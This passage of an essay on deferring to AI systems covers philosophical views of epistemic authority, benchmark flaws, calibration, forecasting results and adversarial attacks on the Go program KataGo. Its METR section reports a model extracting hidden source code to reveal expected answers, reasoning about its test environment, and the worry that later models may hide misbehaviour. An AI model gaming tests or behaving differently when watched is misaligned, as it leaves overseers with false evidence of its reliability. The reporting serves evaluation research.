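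A worse evaluation can still add information to a better one, even when both use the same evidence. If the physician's errors are independent of the system's, her agreement makes its answer more likely to be right. A mathematician may become more confident in a sum she did in her head when a weaker colleague gets the same total, because the match makes a mistake less likely. A preemptionist who thinks the physician should ignore her own reading would also have to show that it adds nothing once she knows the system's answer.

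### What a person may lose by replacing her reasons

Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Trent Dougherty have defended versions of the total evidence view. They accept that an expert's word can carry great weight but deny that it removes other reasons from consideration. One of their objections is that people who follow the preemptionist's advice lose information, because authorities are fallible and a patient or a junior doctor sometimes knows a fact that the authority overlooked.

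Another objection is that an authority can be badly wrong. Lackey gives the example of a trusted pastor who tells a member of his church that women are morally inferior to men. If she accepts him as an authority on morals, and his word replaces all her own reasons, she seems to have no way left to notice that he is wrong. In a much-discussed medical version, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour.

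Zagzebski replied that the patient is surer that she should not take the pills than that her doctor is an authority, so she should stop treating the doctor as one. This makes sense if preemption is a conditional requirement: if you judge that a source is an authority on a question, adopt its answer. You can comply by adopting the answer or by withdrawing the judgment. Suppose the patient was 99% sure that her doctor knew better than she did on any medical question, and 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. She has more reason to give up the first belief than the second. A critic can answer that she is now using the reasons that the doctor's word was supposed to replace.

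Grundmann thinks Zagzebski's reply fails, and proposes a narrower form of preemption in which an authority's verdict replaces only the reasons that belong to its field. The patient needs no pharmacology to know that nobody can swallow 4,000 pills an hour, so she can use common sense to reject the advice. But she cannot reject a verdict just because it seems absurd to her. Grundmann gives the example of a rope tied tightly around the equator. If someone adds 12 metres to it, most people expect the gap between the rope and the ground to stay close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round. *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, by Hexsel, also defends a restricted version, in which a person may rationally disagree with an authority in only a limited range of cases.

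Grundmann's restriction helps patients more than physicians, because nearly all of a radiologist's reasons about a scan belong to radiology. Under the restriction, she could reject a report of a tumour wider than the patient's chest, but not one that contradicts her training. That may be the right policy if the system is far better than she is, since some of its correct answers will look wrong to her. If the system is only slightly better, the policy makes her discard a lot of good judgment to prevent a few mistaken overrides.

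The critics also worry that preemption separates beliefs from the reasons that support them. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption gives especially strange results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. Suppose the physician and the system both call a spot cancer, and she does so because of its ragged edge. A preemptionist would have her base her belief on the system's report instead of the edge. She would still believe the spot is cancer but understand less well why. If she later learned that the patient had moved during the scan and blurred the edge, she might not see that this bears on her diagnosis. Preemptionists who care only about true beliefs can accept some loss of understanding, but they also have to explain why the system's agreement should not make her more confident.

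In *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, Jäger rejects another argument for preemption: that trusting an authority means lowering one's guard and therefore giving up one's own reasons. This argument hardly applies to AI systems in any case, because people can rely on a system based on its track record without trusting it.

### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks which view suits AI. He starts from Jäger's definition of authority. A source is an authority for a person, in a given field and at a given time, if it is in a substantially better position than she is to reach some goal such as true belief, if this makes it able and prepared to help her reach that goal, and if she correctly believes all this. Lange calls an AI system that meets this definition an "artificial epistemic authority". Some other accounts require an authority to have beliefs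 and be able to communicate its reasons, and many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs. Lange finds it intuitively compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities, and treats this as a reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs.

Lange argues that all three objections to preemption become stronger for AI. An opaque system with an excellent record can seem infallible, so its users may assume that its verdict already accounts for whatever they know. Bad authorities become harder to escape because algorithms can shape what people see and believe without their noticing. He adds that AI systems do not show the signs of failure that people look for in human experts, such as hesitation and self-doubt. A doctor who defers to a black-box system also gives up her own reasons without learning the system's, though she could often reconstruct roughly why a colleague reached a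 diagnosis.

Lange bases these arguments on general features of AI systems and does not test them. They fit an image classifier that returns only a label better than a language model, which can give reasons and express doubt, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer. The argument about seeming infallibility is also about how people are likely to misuse preemption. A preemptionist can agree that a physician should not believe a system is infallible and still think she should adopt its answers.

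Lange proposes instead that the user defer by default, and withhold or reconsider deference only if at least one of four conditions holds. He presents this as a total evidence view, in which the system's output adds to the user's reasons and does not replace them. A preemptionist, however, can allow for each of the four conditions.

| Lange's condition | Example with the scan | How a preemptionist can treat it |
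|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The patient is a child, and the hospital tested the system only on adults. | The system is not an authority on this scan. |
| Evidence of unreliability | The system has repeatedly flagged surgical clips as cancer. | The physician stops judging it to be an authority. |
| Conflicting authority | A chest specialist with an equally good record reads a scar. | Two authorities disagree, so she suspends judgment. |
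| Novel evidence | She finds a five-year-old film that the system has not seen. | The system did not evaluate the film, so its verdict does not undercut that evidence. |

In an ordinary disagreement where none of the conditions holds, the physician defers under Lange's rule, as she would under preemption. Suppose she reads the image as a scar because of the smooth edge, and the system, which had the same image, reports cancer. To weigh her own reasons, she would have to ask how strong they were. If her readings were 95% reliable when she felt this sure, she might override a system that was only 70% confident. Lange's rule has no step for judging the strength of her reasons, so as a procedure for choosing an answer, it is preemption with exceptions.

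Lange's view does differ from strict preemption the rest of the time, because the user has to keep thinking about the cases to notice when a condition holds. He takes this to be an argument for human oversight that depends on accuracy alone and not on moral responsibility, and he expects the continued thinking to slow the loss of skill. But a preemptionist also has to watch the system, since that is the only way to know whether it is still an authority. The two views differ more once the user has new evidence. Lange lets her either give the evidence to the system for an updated answer or weigh her own reasoning against the system's conclusion. He says less about conflicting authorities. Under his rule, the physician with the chest specialist's opinion knows that she should pause, but not whether to order the biopsy.

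Much depends on how strictly she reads the condition about novel evidence. Lange's wording covers independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, and a physician can find one in almost any case. In Grove and Meehl's tally, such information seldom put clinicians ahead of a formula. New evidence is therefore a good reason to look at the case again, but it justifies an override only if it is strong enough to reverse odds that otherwise favour the system, as the old film did.

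Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities. They would need sustained accuracy in their field, continuing reliability checks and some way for users to notice when one of the four conditions arises. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a procedure for questioning odd results. It is reasonable for users to distrust a system that does not meet these standards.

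A peer-level system cannot be an authority under Lange's definition, because it is not in a substantially better position than its user. The rule would also be of little use with such a system. If the physician is a comparably reliable human authority, her own disagreement with the system counts as disagreement from an authority of equal standing, so the rule never requires her to defer.

### When the system is an equal

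Philosophers have a separate literature on disagreement between peers, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people think both should become much less confident until they have checked the sum. The equal-weight view generalises this reaction, holding that neither party should favour an answer because it is her own.

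Adam Elga made this view more precise. Before working through a case, you estimate how likely you are to be right if the two of you disagree in circumstances like these. If you then disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. For true peers with only two possible answers, it is 50%. Elga's version also allows for peers who are equally accurate overall but not on a particular scan. If the physician's record shows that she is right in 70% of her disagreements with the system about patients who have had lung surgery, she should be 70% confident that she is right when they disagree about such a patient.

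Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view gives too little importance to the evidence the two parties started from. Suppose a careful reading of the scan would put the chance of cancer at 80%, but the physician's estimate is 20% and the system's is 30%. If she gives the two estimates equal weight and settles on 25%, she has only averaged two mistakes. Kelly holds that her belief should depend on the scan as well as on the disagreement, so someone who read the evidence correctly may stay more confident than someone who misread it. This seems right as a standard for judging the two parties afterwards, but it helps the physician less at the time, because she would feel that she had read the scan correctly whether or not she had.

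Lackey allows a highly confident person to hold her ground in some disagreements, partly because she knows more about her own state than about the other person's. For example, she can be sure that she is sober and not joking. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann rejects both Kelly's view and the equal-weight view, arguing that they give the wrong answers in some imagined cases. He defends a version of preemption for peers instead.

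### Whether a disagreement can show that the other party is not a peer

Elga argues that the physician can't conclude that the system is worse than she is just because it calls this obvious scar a cancer. She would be giving herself credit for being right without any independent sign that she was. Suppose she and the system are each right on 90% of scans and disagree on 180 in 1,000. If she counts every disagreement as the system's error, she will conclude that it is right only 82% of the time. It would seem worse than she is, even though she had learned nothing about who was right. Under Christensen's principle of independence, when she judges how reliable the system is on a question, she should set aside the reasoning that led to her own answer. She should therefore score the system against biopsies and later follow-up, not her own readings.

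Christensen also discusses a more extreme restaurant case, and Grundmann gives a version of it. Five friends share a bill of €242, and one says that each owes €450. The others do not have to give this answer equal weight, because nobody's share can be larger than the whole bill. They can see that the answer is wrong without relying on their own division. The equal-weight view can allow for this, because the friend's good record is weak evidence of how often he is right when he gives an impossible answer.

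A physician can use the same test on an AI system. If it reports a nodule in the left lung of a patient whose left lung has been removed, she can conclude that it has malfunctioned or has the wrong scan. But if it classifies a smooth spot as malignant and she thinks the spot is benign, she cannot conclude that it has failed, because her only reason to think so is the reading in dispute. If she and the system are equally reliable, she then has no reason to prefer either answer.

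### Deferring to a probability

Most of the debate about preemption is about whether to believe or disbelieve something, while many AI systems report probabilities. Formal epistemologists, who use probability theory to study rational belief, write complete deference as

P(cancer | the system's probability of cancer is x) = x.

The left side is the physician's probability of cancer once she learns the system's. If the system reports 90%, she moves to 90%, whatever she thought before. *Deference Done Right* lists other things people may want to defer to in this way, including objective chances and their own future opinions. A person who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally be 50% confident that it will.

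Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to an expert: a "database expert" has more information than you do, while an "analyst expert" is better at working out what a piece of information shows. A language model that has read a patient's whole chart may be a database expert for a physician who has read only the last page. An imaging system that has the same scan as the physician can only be an analyst expert for her.

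This distinction matters when the physician has evidence that the system lacks. If she thinks of the system as an analyst, she should not simply adopt its current probability. She should adopt the probability it would give if it also had her evidence, which in symbols is

P(cancer | E, and the system's probability of cancer given E is x) = x,

where E is her extra evidence. Elga calls an expert whom one treats in this way a "guru". An amateur detective who finds a clue that the police missed may be unable to guess what the chief inspector would make of it, and does best to hand it over. A physician can do the same with a language model by typing in the report on the old film and asking again. An imaging system that accepts only the present scan cannot take the film into account, so she has to estimate its importance herself.

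Complete deference can go wrong even when there is no extra evidence. Suppose scars and cancers are equally common, the system is right on 90% of scans of either kind, the physician is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. She reads a scan as a scar, so she puts the chance of cancer at 20%. The system puts it at 90%. If she defers completely, she adopts the system's 90%, but the disagreement formula gives only 69%. Cancer is the more likely diagnosis at either figure. But suppose a surgeon offers to remove part of the lung without a biopsy, which is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 80%. Complete deference would lead her to accept an operation she should refuse. Her own estimate of 20% would have led her to refuse it, even though the system is more accurate than she is.

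Complete deference would be correct if her reading added nothing to the system's. With these accuracies, that happens when both misread the same scan in about 88 of every 1,000 cases. The system is then right about 90% of the time whether she agrees with it or not. If they share fewer errors than that, her agreement should raise her confidence in the system's answer and her disagreement should lower it. So the total evidence view can be right about how confident she should be even when a preemptionist would choose the same diagnosis.

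Dorst, Levinstein and Salow (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, define deferring to an expert as preferring to use the expert's opinions instead of your own for any decision you might face. They show that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours. The physician in the example does not meet this demanding standard, because she would rather use the system's opinions to name the diagnosis but her own to decide on immediate surgery. A better overall score on a test set is therefore not enough to show that a system's probabilities should guide every decision in a hospital.

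Dorst and colleagues proposed this definition because the older principles fail for experts who are "modest", meaning less than certain that they deserve deference. Suppose an expert has certain opinions but is only 90% sure that those are the opinions an expert should have. Complete deference would then require you to be only 90% sure that these are the expert's opinions, even while supposing that they are, which is inconsistent. A revised principle avoids the contradiction, but Dorst and colleagues point out that it also lets you defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert, whose opinions tend to mislead. Their own principle lies between the two and allows deference to some modest experts but not to anti-experts.

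The physician may herself be unsure whether the system is better than she is. If both have the same evidence, one proposal is that she take a weighted average of the two probabilities:

new probability = w × system's probability + (1 − w) × her own,

where w is how sure she is that the system is superior. If she is 95% sure, and the two probabilities are 90% and 20%, she ends up at 86.5%. Her own opinion drops out only if w is exactly 1, and nobody should be that certain about a source. So on this proposal the total evidence view wins in principle, but for a system with a long and well-checked record the result is so close to complete deference that it will seldom change a decision. When the two parties hold independent evidence, the log-odds rule is more suitable than an average.

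### Whether AI is an authority or an instrument

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether people should defer to AI systems as they defer to experts. A physician uses a thermometer reading as one piece of her own evidence, knowing roughly how far off it may be, rather than deferring to it. In 2026 philosophers argued over whether AI systems are more like thermometers or colleagues.

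Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticises the common argument that laypeople may trust an opaque AI system just as they trust an expert whose reasoning they cannot follow. She denies that both are "black boxes" that merit the same blind trust merely because both are opaque. In a talk at the Collège de France, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also objected to describing such systems as making decisions or issuing diagnoses. She prefers the term "epistemic technologies".

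Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI systems can be sources of authority and trust, not that they are experts. They argue that Boisseau's objections to this more modest claim fail. They also suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, describes a similar overlap, in which instruments that learn from data now draw inferences that scientists used to draw themselves, but she does not conclude that these instruments are agents in any strong sense.

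Other philosophers want to reserve the word "expert" for people, or at least for teams that include people. According to *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, but a person who uses a system well can form a hybrid with it, and the hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes to avoid the problem by reasoning about AI systems as if they were human witnesses, without claiming that they have intentions. Scientists similarly use models they know to be literally false.

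Whether the system has beliefs matters less to the physician than the dispute may suggest. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment*, which assumes preemption, argues that people can rely on experts without believing them on their authority. *Of Opaque Oracles* gives the example of AlphaFold2, an opaque system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists can rely on it without trusting anyone who understands its inner workings. Similarly, the physician can have good grounds to adopt a system's answer if it has a strong record on this kind of scan and has already used the evidence she has. Neither condition depends on the system having beliefs. Whether it has them may matter more for other questions, such as who owes the patient an explanation.

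Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind medicine, which looks for causes that empirical research can support. Medical AI uses a different method, which finds accurate statistical correlations. They conclude that, as long as medicine seeks causes as well as correlations, medical AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice and serve as one of the doctor's tools.

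This argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. A physician choosing a drug has to know what it will do to the patient, and a correlation between taking it and recovering may only show that healthier patients tend to receive it. To tell whether a spot is cancer, she needs a sign that reliably accompanies cancer, even if it doesn't cause the disease. If a system identifies cancers more accurately than she does on new patients like hers, she has a reason to accept its diagnosis even if nobody can explain the correlation it uses. But without an explanation, she has less warning of when that correlation will break down, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner.

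## Finding out how reliable a system is when it may be better than its examiners

A physician who cannot explain how a system recognises cancer has to go by its track record, so it matters how the hospital compiled that record. Suppose 100 of 1,000 spots are cancers and the system flags 80 of those cancers. If the hospital biopsies only the flagged spots and files the rest as scars, its records will show no missed cancers until the patients with the other 20 fall ill. To get a fair count, the hospital has to settle each diagnosis independently of the system's answer, for example by following every patient for two years.

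The earlier cases also have to resemble the present one, and there have to be enough of them.

### How many cases are enough

A system that has made no errors so far may still have an error rate well above zero. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of getting *n* cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the error rate at which a clean run of that length would have only a 5% chance of happening:

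(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* cases without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. That bound is about 1% after 300 scans without an error and about 0.1% after 3,000. If the system makes one error in those 3,000 scans, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the hospital needs roughly 4,700 scans in total, with no second error, to bring it back to 0.1%.

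The bound holds only for a mix of cases like the one in the sample. Suppose 12 of the 300 patients had already lost part of a lung, and the system read all 12 correctly. Its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 22%.

Showing that the system is better than the physician also takes many scans, because those that both get right or both get wrong don't indicate which is more accurate. In the earlier example, where the system is right on 90% of scans and she is right on 80%, they disagree on about 26 scans in 100, and the system is right on 18 of those. If they were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. A study of 100 scans could therefore easily fail to establish a ten-point lead in accuracy.

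We learn little from even a large set of cases if they are all much too easy or much too hard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, made this complaint about the gold medals that AI systems won at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved before.

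### When the examiners write the answer key

A biopsy can settle whether a spot is cancer, but many questions have no such test, so examiners grade a system against the answers experts think are right. If the system is better than those experts, the examiners will sometimes mark its correct answers wrong.

Suppose experts write the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions and get 90% of them right. A system gets 95% right, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. It agrees with the key on 86% of the questions, because both are right on 85.5% and both are wrong on 0.5%. A colleague who trained with the experts gets only 90% right, but she shares half of her mistakes with them. She agrees with the key on 90%, so she scores higher than the system even though she makes twice as many errors.

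FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, shows how many errors can survive expert review. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and other experts checked each problem. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, also gave an early estimate of 7%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

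Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. On the corrected problems, the models kept roughly the same ranking but all scored higher. The old scores were therefore reasonably good for choosing the best model, but anyone who used them to decide whether a model was good enough to rely on would have underestimated every model. Some errors may remain, because an AI-assisted review is most likely to find a mistake where the AI's answer differs from the key. If the mathematician and the AI made the same mistake, neither will notice it.

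Software benchmarks replace the answer key with automated tests, but people write those too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real projects, and a model passes a task if its code passes tests that the model has not seen. OpenAI selected the 500 tasks in 2024 after three engineers reviewed each candidate. The company later audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

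About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, were flawed. If the remaining tasks were sound, a perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements would have scored about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which left little room to measure improvement.

The audit also found that models could gain marks for having seen the answers, as well as lose them for correct solutions. Every model that OpenAI probed had memorised the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning showed that it had memorised a parameter name that the tests required but the description did not state. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

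One way to test a system that may be better than its examiners is to use questions that nobody has answered but whose answers a computer program can check. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of such problems, which mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. This only works where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and no similar program exists for checking a treatment plan.

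### How the test set-up changes the score

A test score measures a model together with the software used to run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The organisation ARC Prize tests models on it through a "harness", a program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it keep only the notes it chose to write down, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

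ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other harness measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. A hospital should care most about the set-up closest to its own. If its software drops the early part of a long patient record, for example, a score from a system that kept everything will be too high.

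OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed the same two settings. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support this explanation.

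Examiners also have to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

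| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Someone who wants to use the model's code should count cheating as failure, perhaps as worse than an ordinary failure, because code that passes the tests gives a reviewer less reason to look for the problem. Another limitation is that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. A model that completed all five could still fail on up to 45% of such tasks, by the exact version of the rule of three.

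METR also noticed the model reasoning about the test environment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less often, because they may have learned to avoid detection. An image classifier's clean record does not raise this worry, since a classifier cannot behave well just because someone is testing it. METR's independence was also limited, because it tested the model under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.

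### Whether the system knows when it is likely to be wrong

An expert can defer more selectively if the system's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. A system is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, then gives another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 15 percentage points and zero, so its average calibration error is 7.5 points.

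A useless system can be perfectly calibrated. If 20% of spots are cancers, a system that reports a 20% chance for every spot has no calibration error, but it does not help the physician decide whom to biopsy. Researchers therefore also use scores that reward telling cases apart. The best known is the Brier score,

average of (p − o)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The system that always reports 20% scores 0.16. Suppose another system gives 60% to a quarter of the spots and about 7% to the rest, and cancers turn up at those rates. It is just as well calibrated but scores about 0.11, because it separates risky spots from safe ones.

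The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while someone who says 90% can expect a worse score of 0.25. A logarithmic score has the same property but penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Its penalty for giving 1% to something that then happens is more than six times the penalty for giving it 50%.

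Language models have done badly on some calibration tests. In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of a few thousand very hard questions, and asked several leading models to state their confidence in each answer. All of them had calibration errors above 70 points. The exam exaggerated their overconfidence, because its makers had thrown out questions that the models of the time could answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 70% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 700 right. If an examiner discards those 700 questions, the model will appear 70% confident and always wrong on the remaining 300. The result is still a reason to be wary of a model's stated confidence on unusually hard questions, but it is a poor guide to how current models, which have replaced the ones tested, behave on ordinary questions.

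### Forecasting, where events supply the answers

Forecasting tests provide more recent evidence of how good AI systems' probabilities are. They also avoid the answer-key problem, because nobody knows the answers when the test begins, so there is no key for an examiner to get wrong or a model to have memorised. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, gives this as a reason for testing AI systems on questions about the future.

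In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It used a logarithmic score in which zero means the teams did equally well and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. An AI team had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. On a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the AI team gave it roughly 41%, and a score of −1.25 means it gave about 49%. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten beat every individual AI system.

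By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. ForecastBench scores probabilities, so a badly miscalibrated system would have had difficulty matching them. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. The confidence intervals were also wide, and failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that two groups are equal.

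According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The winner of such a large contest was probably lucky as well as skilful. Before that Cup ended, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* had compared such successes to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its writer works with an AI forecasting company and might have been expected to present them more favourably. He also says that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident in their own reasoning.

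Together, these results are good evidence that the best systems are at peer level on short-range questions about public events, but weaker evidence that any system is superior.

### Why a superb record can hide a gross error

The clearest example of a very strong system with a serious hidden weakness comes from the board game Go. By 2022, the program KataGo was much stronger than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a second program purely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

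The attacker let KataGo form a ring around a small group of its stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. People could see the threat, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo without computer help during the games.

KataGo's excellent record accurately reflected its reliability in the kinds of games it usually played. The rule of three applies only when future cases come from the same source as past ones, and they don't when an opponent searches for positions that KataGo will lose. No number of wins in ordinary games could therefore bound its error rate against such an opponent.

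*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by several of the same researchers, tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the losing positions, putting a program through repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but all of them failed once the researchers trained a new attacker against the improved program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. A weakness ought to be easier to find and repair in Go than in medicine, because Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

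Few people have a reason to design lung scans that fool a classifier, so the radiologist is less exposed than KataGo was. But an insurer that uses AI to check claims, or a company that uses it to detect malicious code, faces people who will search for whatever the system misses.

### Signs that a record may not carry over

The physician should be more doubtful if the patient, the scanner or the image settings differ from those in the test. Lange's condition about domain mismatch would usually arise this way in a hospital. She should also ask whether the supplier has updated the system, because Astra's scores show how much a change in the surrounding software can matter even when the model stays the same. If a system changes quickly, its record may be out of date by the time the outcomes are known, since a two-year follow-up covers the version the hospital used two years ago.

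A small change in the question can also make a system's record a poor guide to its reliability. An AI that is good at predicting whether a party will win an election may be much worse at predicting how its victory would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the best human forecasters. Similarly, a good record at finding cancers doesn't show that a system can predict which patients will benefit from surgery.

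Some warning signs appear before anyone knows the right answers. Suppose the system normally flags 20% of spots, or about 40 in 200. If it flags 60 of the next 200, either the patients or the system's behaviour has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in 1,000 times. A sudden rise in disagreements with the physician is also worth investigating, although it does not show which of them has become less reliable. She can test a single answer by running the system again on a slightly different crop of the scan. She should give the diagnosis less weight if it changes, but she learns less if it stays the same, because a system can make the same mistake every time.

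When the hospital buys a new scanner, it can run the AI system in the background for a while and let physicians diagnose without seeing the system's answers. This provides the independent human readings needed for a fair comparison. But even if the system makes no errors on the first 300 scans, the hospital can only be 95% confident that the system's error rate on the new scanner is below 1%.

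## How experts paired with a stronger system perform

A hospital may have good evidence that its AI system is more accurate than a physician, but their separate accuracy records do not show how accurate she will be when she sees the system's answers. Researchers have therefore run experiments that compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

A person and an AI system together show augmentation if they do better than the person alone, and synergy if they do better than either alone. Suppose a physician is right on 80% of scans, the system on 90%, and the physician with the system's help on 86%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the system alone would have been right on four more scans in every 100. If the law requires a physician to sign every report, the hospital should care about augmentation. If the system could report alone, the hospital needs synergy, or some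 other benefit, to justify the physician's time.

### Results from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured all three kinds of performance. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code, so the scores were not directly comparable. The researchers converted each result into an effect size called Hedges' g:

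g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower. The 106 experiments produced 370 effect sizes.

| What the combination is compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
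|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, when choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

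On average there was augmentation (people with AI outperformed people alone) but no synergy (they did not outperform the better of the two working alone). When the AI was the stronger party, people did much better with it than alone (g = 0.74), but still worse than the AI did alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study that used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If the errors were independent, either the person or the AI, or both, would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI therefore came close to that limit on birds, but on reviews they were less accurate than the AI alone.

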